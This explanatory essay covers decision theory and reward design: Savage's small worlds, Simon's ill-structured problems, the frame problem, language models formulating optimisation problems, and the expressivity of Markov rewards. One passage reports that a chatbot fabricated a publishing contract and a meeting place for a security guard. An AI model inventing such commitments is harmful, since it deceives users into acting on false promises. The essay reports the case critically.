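Recharging is worth 15.25 whatever p is. Searching is better if 3.475p is more than 3, or p is more than about 0.863. The next table compares a robot that always searches at low battery with one that always recharges.

| Chance that a search from low doesn't run the battery flat | Value of low: search | Value of low: recharge | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
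| 0.6 | 11.25 | 15.25 | Recharge |
| 0.7 | 12.36 | 15.25 | Recharge |
| 0.8 | 13.91 | 15.25 | Recharge |
| 0.85 | 14.94 | 15.25 | Recharge |
| 0.9 | 16.22 | 15.25 | Search |
| 1 | 20 | 15.25 | Search |

An engineer who is sure that the battery's true chance of lasting through a search is between 0.5 and 0.8 can stop measuring. Even ten searches would be fairly good evidence, because if the true chance were 0.863, the battery would last through six or fewer of them only about 4% of the time.

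Two errors together can matter when neither does alone, so it helps to vary the numbers in pairs. If a rescue costs c instead of 3, searching becomes best when p exceeds c/(c + 0.475). This threshold is 0.68 when a rescue costs 1 and about 0.955 when it costs 10. An engineer who has overstated the cost of a rescue and understated p may have the wrong policy even though p is well below 0.863.

A test of this kind covers only the numbers already in the table. The three-step recharge changed the best policy even though every probability and reward stayed the same. It is therefore worth changing the structure too, by adding an option, splitting a state or lengthening a step, although the engineer has to think of each change first.

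### Small worlds

Savage knew of this limit. His example in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten.

| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
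| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

This is a small world, a simplified decision problem whose states and outcomes someone has listed in advance. It leaves out many possibilities, such as the cook smelling the egg or putting it in water, the saucer breaking, or the guests not wanting an omelette. Each outcome also involves further decisions that the table doesn't show, such as what to cook if there is no omelette.

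Savage explained the idea with two opposing proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory follows the first, so an agent should compare complete plans for everything that may happen and choose one at the outset. Taken to its extreme, this would require people to choose, today, a fully detailed policy for the rest of their lives. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a world as small if it is always feasible to look before leaping, and large if there are some bridges that one cannot cross before coming to them.

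Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), in which Savage's son defends his father's approach, quotes the book's remark that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play chess in this way. The rules of chess determine every possible position, so a complete list exists in principle but is far too long. For a picnic, nobody could say when the list was complete. A faster computer helps with chess, but it does little for the picnic until someone has decided which possibilities, such as wasps, to include.

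In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) notes that Savage, whose theory of rational choice is the best known, called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world. Binmore complains that Savage's modern followers apply it everywhere. Savage thought that people in a large world could deliberately confine their attention to a world small enough for the proverb "Look before you leap". His theory depends on this step, but he said that he could not formulate criteria for choosing the small world, and that the choice may depend on judgement and experience for which nobody can give complete general principles.

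Benk and Sokol find that research on AI advice tends to skip this step. In a typical experiment, researchers vary how reliable an AI system is and measure how often people follow it. This requires a known right answer, so the researchers replace an open-ended decision with a small-world version of it. In the hiker's case, they could check whether the left path is shorter, and by that measure the advice was good. Benk and Sokol argue from the literature and one invented story, without an experiment of their own. They also cite with approval the claim that a decision is nearly trivial once someone has supplied its structure, which is true of the omelette but not of chess.

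### Problems that change during the work

An architect cannot list all possible houses before starting to design one. In Simon's account, the client states a few needs and a budget, and the architect multiplies the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it as a constraint. Other requirements come up during the design. When thinking about the heating, the architect remembers that the house has to stay at 70 °F when it is −5 °F outside, and then has to consider how much heat the walls let through. The materials might include steel, fieldstone or even ice. At any moment the architect is working on a fairly well-structured problem, such as the heating, but the house as a whole has no fixed list of options or test of success.

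As evidence that people do work like this, Simon cites a 1923 description by Sir Oswyn Murray, a senior Admiralty official, of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords began with four criteria: speed, range, firepower and armour. The Director of Naval Construction then drew up several rough schemes, with estimates of size and cost, so even the first list of options had to be worked out. After the Sea Lords had agreed on the general lines, the engineers placed the engines, shafts and funnels, and the ordnance department placed the guns and magazines. Specialists in torpedoes and electricity came next, followed by those responsible for boats, anchors, wireless and navigation. Each brought requirements that nobody had stated at the beginning.

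Murray thought the last stage was the hardest. By then it was clear that the requirements overlapped and that the ship could not fully meet them all within its limits. The fourteen or so departments met at round-table conferences and agreed on the compromises that would least reduce the ship's value. If the Sea Lords had written their four criteria into a formula at the start and given it to a computer, they would have received the best ship by those criteria, but it might have had no room for the wireless. They could not have added the other criteria in advance either, because how much the position of a magazine matters depends on where the engines are. Murray was describing his own service, presumably at its most orderly, and he gives no evidence on whether this process produced better ships.

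Simon acknowledges that working piece by piece has risks. A later step can undo an earlier one unnoticed, so the finished design may violate a requirement that it met halfway through. The order of the steps also affects the result. An architect who draws the façade first will design a different house from one who starts with the floor plan, even for the same client and site. Likewise, an engineer who writes down the robot's rewards before its options may get a different MDP from one who starts with the options.

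Simon concludes that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague. Choosing a single chess move can be a well-structured problem, if "best" means the highest score by some approximate measure. Playing a whole game is not, because the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. A robot in a real building also faces a changing problem. Its internal description omits most of the building and predicts the effects of its actions imperfectly, so it has to keep revising the description and solve a slightly different problem each time. In Simon's view, the two kinds of problem may differ only in the amount of potentially relevant knowledge. But he warns that a problem-solver fits new information into its existing categories, and so tends to keep its existing formulation. For example, a robot whose description has only two battery levels will classify every reading as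 high or low, and may never add a third level even if it needs one.

The design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber gave a more pessimistic account in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called public policy problems "wicked" and listed ten characteristics of them. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because how people explain the problem determines which solutions they will accept. It has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Its solutions can be judged better or worse, but not true or false. Nobody can list all the possible solutions, and each attempt leaves consequences that planners can't undo.

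A town that needs a hospital might begin by trying to minimise average travel time. Residents of an outlying village might then object that the average hides their hour-long journey, doctors might point out that a central site has no room to expand, and someone might ask whether three clinics would serve the town better than one hospital. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) gives the larger example of climate change. People who see it as a problem of emissions will consider different measures from those who see it as a problem of protecting places like Venice, and the second group must still choose between raising the city and putting barriers across the lagoon.

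Designing the battleship was an ill-structured problem but not a very wicked one, because the fourteen departments had one employer and a Board that could end the argument. A town council can also vote, but the vote does not make the villagers accept its definition of the problem. More knowledge might have completed the navy's description, whereas the villagers and the council could agree on every journey time and still disagree about how to define the problem. Some of Rittel and Webber's ten characteristics of wicked problems have little to do with formulation. A decision that nobody can repeat or undo may be easy to write down, like a bet at known odds. A hospital planner can also reasonably use a computer to calculate the travel times for every candidate site while the argument about criteria continues.

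### Can an algorithm decide what is relevant?

Savage left the choice of a small world to judgement. Simon thought that a program could make this choice by recognising familiar features of a situation and retrieving the information associated with them from memory. Several philosophers and biologists have argued that no program could make it.

The difficulty first appeared in a narrow, technical form in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in formal logic. They found that stating what an action changes wasn't enough. If a robot picks up a can, it does not follow logically that the walls keep their colour or that the door stays open, so the programmer has to add a statement for each. A hundred actions and a thousand facts would require nearly 100,000 such statements. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. Logicians have largely solved it with a general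 rule that everything stays as it was unless the action is described as changing it. The problem does not arise in an MDP, because the table gives the complete next state for every action.

Philosophers then used the name for the broader question of how an agent can find the few facts that matter without examining all the ones that don't. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The bomb goes off while the robot is still proving that removing the battery will not change the colour of the walls. Its designers build another robot that labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant, but it is destroyed too, because it has thousands of irrelevant implications to label.

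Hubert Dreyfus had argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that further rules could not help. Which facts matter depends on the context, so the program needs rules for recognising the context. But those rules must pick out the relevant features of the situation, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context, and so on without end. People avoid the regress, he thought, because they are already involved in a situation through their bodies, needs and skills, so they do not have to start from neutral facts.

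Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the argument to all living things. Their case comes down to four steps:

1. An agent can apply rules of inference only to a well-defined problem.
2. The world mostly presents ill-defined problems, so the agent must first work out what is relevant.
3. No algorithm can fully capture this process.
4. Organisms do it all the time, so their agency and cognition are not computational.

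The first step is true if "well-defined" only means that the input has a fixed format, which is a weak requirement. A camera delivers the same grid of pixels whatever is in front of it, and a program can calculate from the pixels which parts of the scene deserve attention, without anyone specifying what the scene contains. Dreyfus's regress can also stop here. Someone had to choose the camera, and its designers decided that it would register light and not smell. Evolution similarly limited what the hiker can sense, since the hiker can't see ultraviolet.

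Simon would accept the second step, since he thought that problems become well structured only when someone prepares them. The argument depends mainly on the third step, which could mean either that no algorithm identifies what is relevant in every conceivable situation or that no algorithm identifies what is relevant as well as an organism does. The conclusion requires the second meaning. Organisms also fail to notice things that matter, as the hiker did, so a proof that algorithms sometimes fail would not show that organisms do better. The endless variety of situations that an organism may face supports only the first meaning.

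Jaeger and colleagues also support the third step with an argument about where relevance comes from. Some things matter to a living thing because it has to keep producing and repairing itself. In a talk on the same subject, Jaeger says that to be alive "means to generate one's own meaning". A program gets its standard of relevance from its designers or its training. Present-day machines and organisms may well differ in this way. The difference is less of an obstacle for a hospital planner, who already knows what the hospital is for and wants a program to find the relevant facts. It would become an obstacle if the planner expected the program to decide what a hospital should be for.

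Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars offered a different answer to the broader frame problem in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (2005). In their model, many specialised processes run in parallel, each responding only to what it specialises in, and compete to place information in a shared workspace. Unlike Dennett's robots, a machine built this way needs no central process to examine every fact and reject most of them. This removes the bottleneck if the right specialised processes exist. A robot with no process that responds to water on the floor will overlook the water, however well the competition works. Simon's retrieval system has the same limitation, because it can only retrieve what is already in its memory. Neither proposal shows that a machine will notice something that neither its builders nor its experience prepared it for, and it is not obvious that people can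 do this reliably either.

### Language models as formulators

Programs have turned verbal problems into formal ones since the 1960s, when Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT translated algebra word problems into equations. Simon mentions a later program that he wrote with John Hayes, which read instructions in ordinary language and produced the input for a general problem-solving program. Large language models, which learn to continue a passage by training on huge collections of text, now formalise a much wider range of problems. Researchers test them by describing a problem in words, asking for an optimisation model (the quantities to choose, the constraints on them, and a formula to maximise or minimise), and passing the result to a standard solver.

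Leaving a constraint out of the formulation can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a school has to take 100 pupils on a trip. A bus carries 40 and costs 300, a minibus carries 15 and costs 130, and the school has five drivers. With b buses and m minibuses, the school must minimise 300b + 130m, subject to 40b + 15m ≥ 100 and b + m ≤ 5, where b and m are whole numbers. The best answer is one bus and four minibuses, for 820. If the formulator forgets to require whole numbers, the solver returns two and a half buses, for 750. Rounding this up gives three buses for 900, which is 80 more than the best answer.

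A formulator that leaves out the limit on drivers makes an error that is harder to detect. The solver still returns one bus and four minibuses, because that solution needs exactly five drivers. Testers commonly compare only the final number with a reference answer, so they would mark this faulty model as correct. If the school had only four drivers, the right answer would be two buses and two minibuses for 860, but the faulty model would still give 820. A tester can catch such errors by changing the numbers in the description and solving again, much as in the sensitivity test on the robot.

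Some tests have descriptions closer to textbook exercises than others. NL4OPT, which began as a competition in 2022, consists of short word problems similar to the school trip problem. MAMO adds longer and more complex ones, and IndustryOR has 100 problems drawn from industrial applications. A high score on NL4OPT is therefore only weak evidence that a model could formulate a factory's production schedule.

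The tests may also contain errors. If half of the reference answers in a test were wrong, even a perfect formulator would score only about 50%, and 40% would be a rather good result. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect its writers' mistakes. A score close to 100% would be more worrying, since it would suggest that the model had learned the wrong answers.

Even an error-free test of this type covers only the last part of the work. The description of the school trip already contains the options, the number of drivers and the goal, so nobody has to think of taking the train or ask whether one of the pupils uses a wheelchair. Benk and Sokol distinguish three tasks: choosing among options, choosing a strategy (such as following a rule or delegating to an adviser), and deciding which goals, options and criteria count. In the optimisation tests, people have already done the third. In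 Savage's terms, the models translate a small world from words into symbols.

Roitblat goes further and argues that people do nearly all the work in generative AI. By his account, they supply the training data, the network design, the choice of problem and the prompt, while the machine only adjusts parameters. That describes training, but when the school gives a trained model its requirements, the model produces variables and constraints that nobody has written for that trip. Roitblat is more persuasive about a 2024 study that compared a language model with doctors at diagnosis. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's prompt, so part of its result came from their framing of the task. To judge a claim that a model formulated a decision, readers likewise need to know what the model was given.

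Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, consider choosing a site for a new factory, a decision for which no such description exists. The relevant knowledge is spread across national statistics, logistics models, taxes, political developments and the expected effect on the brand. They suggest that an AI system could screen locations and challenge the managers' reasoning if the company first writes down its criteria, including what it means by "political stability" and "logistical resilience". They think it unlikely that a company could hand over the whole decision, partly because dealing with the people involved requires a feeling for social norms. They also describe the goal as clear and measurable, which is hard to reconcile with including the effect on the brand. The company would have to decide how much extra tax a better reputation is worth, and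 the best site could depend on that figure.

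## Turning the goal into a number

The factory's reputation and the robot's rescues each need a numerical value before a computer can weigh them against other things. Decision theorists derive such values from preferences and can state exactly which preferences allow this.

### From preferences to utilities

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard derivation in the 1940s. It starts with comparisons between gambles. A gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a gamble with one entry. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that it finds them equally good. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a gamble that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, list the four axioms:

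| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both) | The agent can compare any two gambles |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferences do not run in a circle |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p strictly between 0 and 1 | Adding the same chance of the same third outcome to both sides changes nothing |
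| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p | Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between |

For example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that gives each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Continuity also provides a way to measure u. Suppose the office manager sets "nothing happens" at 0 and "two cans" at 2. The engineer then offers a gamble between two cans and a rescue, and asks how likely the cans must be for the gamble to be exactly as good as nothing happening. If the manager answers 0.6, the utility x of a rescue must satisfy 0.6 × 2 + 0.4x = 0, so x is −3, the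 figure in the table. If the answer were 0.8, x would be −8.

The manager was free to choose the first two numbers, and any other pair that gave two cans a higher number than nothing would have produced the same preferences. Only the scale and zero point of utility are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius. We can meaningfully say that one rise in temperature is twice as large as another, but not that 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C.

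Many people's choices violate independence. The French economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. He also asked them to choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many take the certain million in the first case and the 10% chance in the second. Yet the two cases differ only in an 89% chance of an outcome that both options share, which is a million in the first case and nothing in the second.

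Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave is a separate question from what their goals are. This answer is reasonable for a designer who is willing to correct inconsistent preferences, but less helpful to an engineer who has to estimate a reward from people's actual answers.

### From utilities to rewards

The utility of a whole history can be converted into rewards for single steps by setting each step's reward to the amount by which that step changed the utility of the history so far. The four axioms are enough for this. But the reward may then depend on everything since the start, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, as in the robot's table.

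Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that the sum of such rewards can express any goal. Whether this is true depends on how it is interpreted. Bowling and colleagues adopt one interpretation, which Abel and colleagues condense into two assumptions. The first is that a goal is a preference between possible histories, or between gambles over histories. The environment limits which histories can occur but isn't part of the goal. The second is that a reward expresses the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the agent's preferences between the histories they produce. Bowling and colleagues compare policies by their histories up to step n, for every n beyond some point. This method leaves out certain goals about an endless future.

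Under these assumptions, they prove that a Markov reward exists for a goal if and only if the goal satisfies the four axioms and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Under the fifth axiom, adding the same step t before each of two histories, A and B, multiplies the difference in their values by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1, which may depend on t but not on A or B.

For example, let A be a search that brings two cans and B a wait that brings one, with utilities of 2 and 1. Now put a wait in front of each. With γ at 0.9, waiting and then searching is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and waiting twice is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.9. The axiom itself mentions no utilities, so it expresses this as indifference between two gambles:

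1/(1 + γ) (t, then A) + γ/(1 + γ) B ~ 1/(1 + γ) (t, then B) + γ/(1 + γ) A

Here the probabilities are 10/19 and 9/19. The left-hand gamble is worth (10 × 2.8 + 9 × 1)/19, and the right-hand gamble is worth (10 × 1.9 + 9 × 2)/19. Both come to 37/19, or about 1.95.

The theorem makes the discount factor part of the goal, so an engineer who lowers it to speed up a calculation gives the robot a different task. The discount may also vary from step to step. For example, it can be 0 on the last move of a game, so that nothing in the next game affects this one.

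Rewards also can't be changed as freely as utilities. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, but adding a constant can. Adding 1 to every reward in the robot's table is harmless, because it adds 10 to the value of every policy. But if a robot loses 1 for each step until it reaches a door, where the run ends, it will hurry to the door. If the engineer adds 2 to every reward, the robot earns 1 for each step and will stay away from the door forever.

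### A demand that battery level and action cannot express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants from a learning agent, Bob, but can only send him rewards. The task she has in mind may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each kind of task, the paper gives an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express.

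Suppose the robot can only search or wait, and may start a run at either battery level. The manager wants it to do the same thing at both levels, so that people know what to expect. "Always search" and "always wait" are then acceptable, while the two policies that search at one level and wait at the other are not. To express this demand, a reward must give both acceptable policies a higher value than both unacceptable ones, but no reward based on battery level and action can do this.

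To prove it, take any such reward, and call a policy optimal if it achieves the highest possible value from both battery levels.

1. Suppose one acceptable policy is not optimal, for example "always search". Then at one of the levels, the robot would earn more by waiting once and searching from then on. If one wait at that level is an improvement, so is waiting every time the robot is at that level. This change raises the value there and cannot lower it at the other level. But the new policy searches at one level and waits at the other, so an unacceptable policy is at least as good as an acceptable one.
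2. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal. Then searching and waiting both attain the maximum in the Bellman equation at both levels. Any combination of them is therefore optimal too, including the two unacceptable policies.

The proof needs only two acceptable policies that differ in exactly two states, so it works in any finite environment where at least two states offer a choice. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the 2021 result as holding for any finite environment. This is slightly too strong, because if there is only one state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies.

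Some demands can be met if the manager allows some acceptable policies to be better than others. Suppose the robot must search at one or both battery levels. If the three acceptable policies all had to be optimal, "always wait" would be optimal as well. But a reward of 1 for searching and 0 for waiting ranks "always search" highest, the two mixed policies lower and "always wait" last, provided that the robot may start at either level. Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment or show that none exists. The running time of these algorithms grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

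One objection is that the robot will follow only one policy anyway. If the manager wants only "always search", a reward of 1 for searching is enough, and the same method works for any policy that always does the same thing in the same state. Skalse and Abate (2024) accept this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, but reply that learning programs rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly. This seems right for a robot learning to walk, but less so for a robot with four policies.

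### Adding memory

The engineer can fix the reward by including the robot's last action in the state. The robot then earns 1 for the first action of a run and for each action that repeats the previous one, and 0 when it switches. If both starting battery levels are equally likely, "always search" and "always wait" are each worth 10. Searching only at high battery is worth about 9.68, and searching only at low battery about 9.61.

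The growth in the number of states is a larger problem. There are now six states instead of two, because each battery level may follow a search, a wait or no earlier action. If the goal depended on everything in the last ten steps, there would be 4¹⁰, or more than a million, combinations of battery level and action, and a learner would need experience of each one that matters. The new reward also ignores cans. To include them, the manager has to decide how many cans to subtract for each switch.

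Memory helps here because the demand violates only temporal indifference, which allows an earlier step to change the difference in value between two options only by multiplying it by a discount. When a run starts with a low battery, searching and waiting are equally good, so the difference is zero and any discount would leave it at zero. But if the robot has just searched with a high battery, only another search meets the demand, so the earlier step has created a difference.

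Even unlimited memory cannot help if the robot always starts with a high battery. A robot that waits at high battery will never reach a low one, so "always wait" and "wait at high, search at low" produce identical histories, and no reward can give them different values. Bowling and colleagues consider this acceptable because they interpret a goal as concerning only what happens. A safety inspector might disagree, because what a machine would do in an emergency matters even if no emergency occurs.

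### Risk and limits on risk

Caution alone does not violate the four axioms. Skalse and Abate mention someone who prefers a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. If utility is the square root of the total, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble only 1.66. At each step, the engineer can reward the robot with the increase in the square root of its total. The robot then gets a smaller reward for the hundredth can than for the first, so the state must include how many cans it has collected. Skalse and Abate show that, without such memory, a Markov reward can't express this kind of caution.

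Other forms of caution cause more trouble. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose its goal is to maximize the average total minus k times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what came first gives a total of 1 every time, which is better if k is more than 2. To do this, the agent has to remember what it received first, so Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and recommend adding memory.

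That produces the right policy in this example, but a variance penalty also violates independence. The agent prefers 2 for certain to 1 for certain. If a coin flip then decides whether it gets its chosen option or 1, the first option becomes an even chance of 2 or 1, which scores 1.5 − 0.25k, while the second is still 1 for certain and scores 1. When k is more than 2, the agent now prefers the second option. A sum of rewards can't represent both preferences, however much memory the agent has.

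Limits on risk can also violate independence. Suppose the manager wants as many cans as possible but allows an average of at most one rescue every two days. The robot collects 10 cans and needs no rescue on a careful day, and collects 20 cans but needs one rescue on a bold day. The manager must prefer only careful days to only bold days, because the latter exceed the limit. But choosing between the two at random with equal probability each day yields an average of 15 cans and stays within the limit, so the manager prefers it to either.

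No penalty for a rescue singles out this mixture. If the penalty is less than 10 cans, every day should be bold, and if it is more, every day should be careful. At exactly 10, all mixtures are equally good, including those that exceed the limit. Such limits are one reason Hamidi and Deacon doubt that a single reward can represent an organism's goals. They grant that several drives are not a problem in themselves, because a fixed formula can combine them.

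A limit of zero rescues also violates continuity. Ten cans without a rescue are better than five cans without one, and both are better than 20 cans with a rescue. But no mixture of the best and worst outcomes is as good as the five cans without being better, because any chance of a rescue exceeds the limit.

One reply is that people who say "never" rarely mean it. A manager who accepted no risk of a colleague tripping over the robot would have to leave it switched off. In such cases, a large but finite penalty expresses the goal better than an absolute ban. The reply is weaker when someone else has set the limit, as with a legal cap on emissions. The engineer can then keep the limit separate from the reward and use an algorithm for constrained MDPs, which allows randomised policies.

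### Several goals kept apart

Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for an agent with several rewards, if any single Markov reward can reproduce the desired ranking of policies, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. Suppose a robot can collect one can per step from either of two floors. With a discount factor of 0.9, always serving one floor gives that floor a value of 10 and the other 0, while tossing a coin at each step gives each floor 5. If the manager wants the worse-served floor to do as well as possible, the coin toss is best. But under any weights, the coin toss scores the average of the two policies that always serve one floor, so it can never score higher than both.

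The theorem also excludes goals that count how many targets the robot has reached, and goals that use one reward only to break ties in another. It has a few trivial exceptions, such as when every policy already meets every target. Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that a group and all its members rank gambles by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member expects equal utility from them. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

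Several rewards can express more than a single reward can, provided the designer doesn't add them up. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards can pick it out. If the robot must act the same at both battery levels, two rewards are enough, with no added memory. The first gives −1 for searching at high battery or waiting at low battery, and the second gives −1 for the other two combinations. Each unacceptable policy scores the minimum of −10 on one of the rewards, while "always search" and "always wait" stay above −10 on both, again if the two starting levels are equally likely. But the rewards only separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, and don't determine which acceptable policy the robot should follow. Miura also gives no algorithm for checking whether a given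 number of rewards is enough.

Bowling and colleagues reply that any such gain in expressiveness comes from giving up at least one axiom. They discuss a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Its designers may find these hard to weigh against one another, but if they want its choices to satisfy the axioms, some set of weights has to exist. They still don't have to choose the weights before knowing their consequences.

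*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues avoided this for donated livers in the United States. They simulated hundreds of rules for deciding which patient gets a liver. One rule ranked patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor. For each rule, they recorded the deaths, the inequality between regions and how far the organs travelled. They could then discard every rule that another one beat on all counts, and leave the choice among the rest to policymakers. The rule policymakers adopt will still contain a number for distance, but they can choose that number by looking at the deaths and inequality it would lead to. For most practical purposes, this is better than asking people for weights in the abstract.

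### Options that nobody can rank

Even when people know all the consequences, they may be unable to rank the options. Completeness allows two options to be equally good, but not incomparable. Abel and colleagues quote Ruth Chang's remark that a stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass.

A small improvement to one option can show whether two options are equal or incomparable. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Suppose the student finds neither option better. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly more useful posting, should make him prefer it. If he still has no preference, the options are incomparable. Wang argues that this difficulty lies in the values themselves and would remain even if the student knew exactly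 what would happen to him and his mother.

According to Wang, no AI agent that works by optimising can detect such a case. If the agent adds up weighted scores, either one option wins or the two tie. If it lists every option that no other option beats on all criteria, the list may include incomparable options, equal options, and even options with an obvious ranking. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Preventing the Holocaust is obviously better, but both options stay on the list because only the second provides cake.

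Wang proposes an agent with several reward functions, each using a different but permissible set of weights, which reports a hard choice when the functions favor different options. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for affordability and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8. If affordability has a weight of 0.6 and architecture 0.4, Lisbon wins by 6.8 to 6.2. If the weights are swapped, Barcelona wins by the same margin. Raising Lisbon's affordability score to 8.2 doesn't change either result, so the choice passes the small-improvement test. Raising it to 10 makes Lisbon win under both sets of weights. The proposal is untested, and it still requires exact numbers, because somebody has to decide that a weight of 0.4 is permissible and 0.39 is not.

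It also doesn't provide a way to handle a hard choice once the agent has found one. The agent could ask a person, but a car in traffic has no time for that. It could choose at random, which is fine for a holiday but not for the student. Wang thinks people can settle such choices by deliberating until their own priorities change. No known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in this way, and Wang doubts building one would be safe.

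Engineers often learn a reward by showing people two histories and asking which is better, and they commonly discard the cases where people cannot say. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) add "equally good" and "incomparable" as possible answers, and infer several rewards from them. Learning becomes harder because "incomparable" is the expected answer when one history is far better on one objective and far worse on another, whichever way round, but not when the two are equal. The error that the learner has to minimise can therefore have two separate minima, and ordinary methods work best when there is only one. The method produces a range of reasonable policies, and somebody still has to choose between them.

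Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can distinguish incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that the answer may also reflect confusion or an ambiguous question, and set those cases aside. A survey could partly separate these possibilities by slightly improving one option and asking again, though this would require more questions.

Hamidi and Deacon's biological argument against completeness is that evolution does not rank grass against grasshoppers. This is less convincing, because completeness concerns a single agent's preferences, and it is not clear that evolution is an agent with preferences.

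### Choices that change the chooser

The axioms assume a single set of preferences. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices undermine this assumption. People learn what being a parent is like only by becoming one, and they may then come to care about different things. Suppose a woman now rates a life without children at 10 and a life with them at 6, but as a mother would rate them at 4 and 9. Either pair of ratings can satisfy every axiom, so the axioms don't determine which pair to use.

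A defender of the axioms can reply that histories may include changes of preference. If the woman can now rank "a life in which I come to love being a parent" against the alternatives, the theorem applies to that ranking. Paul answers that she cannot form such a ranking with any confidence before she knows what the experience is like. Asking other parents gives her some evidence, but satisfied parents judge their lives by values that parenthood may have given them.

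Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, applies this to AI advice. A system can estimate someone's chances of admission to a course or of finding a job afterwards, but it cannot calculate what it will mean to them to have become that person. By giving a score, it may make the question look settled. Ji makes three demands of such systems:

- "Existential honesty" requires them to state which values they assume and what prediction cannot tell.
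- "Ecological rationality" requires them to allow for a person's circumstances, such as whether they have other advisers and could afford a mistake.
- "Counterfactual reparation" requires the institutions that use them to keep records of the advice and give people a second chance when it fails.

Ji argues from philosophy and cases, but the most striking case fits the argument poorly. A security guard in Guangdong wrote poems, and a chatbot promised him a contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and named a place to sign it. No one came, because the chatbot had invented the contract. Telling him the truth would have been enough to protect him. In Ji's other example, which is closer to Paul's problem, a student chooses computer science because AI has made it look valuable, while AI is also changing the jobs the subject leads to.

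None of the three demands supplies the missing number. A more practical response draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, whom Ji also cites. She describes how people gradually come to value something they only partly understand at first. For example, someone considering a new career can take an evening class before resigning. The computer can help plan the class, and the person can postpone rating the career. This does not work for decisions that nobody can try out in part, such as having a child.

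### The form of a goal and its meaning

Abel and Ho propose separating the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences. The form is whatever the agent works with, such as a table of rewards. The meaning is the ranking of policies that the rewards produce. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two tables with different numbers mean the same thing if they rank all policies the same way.

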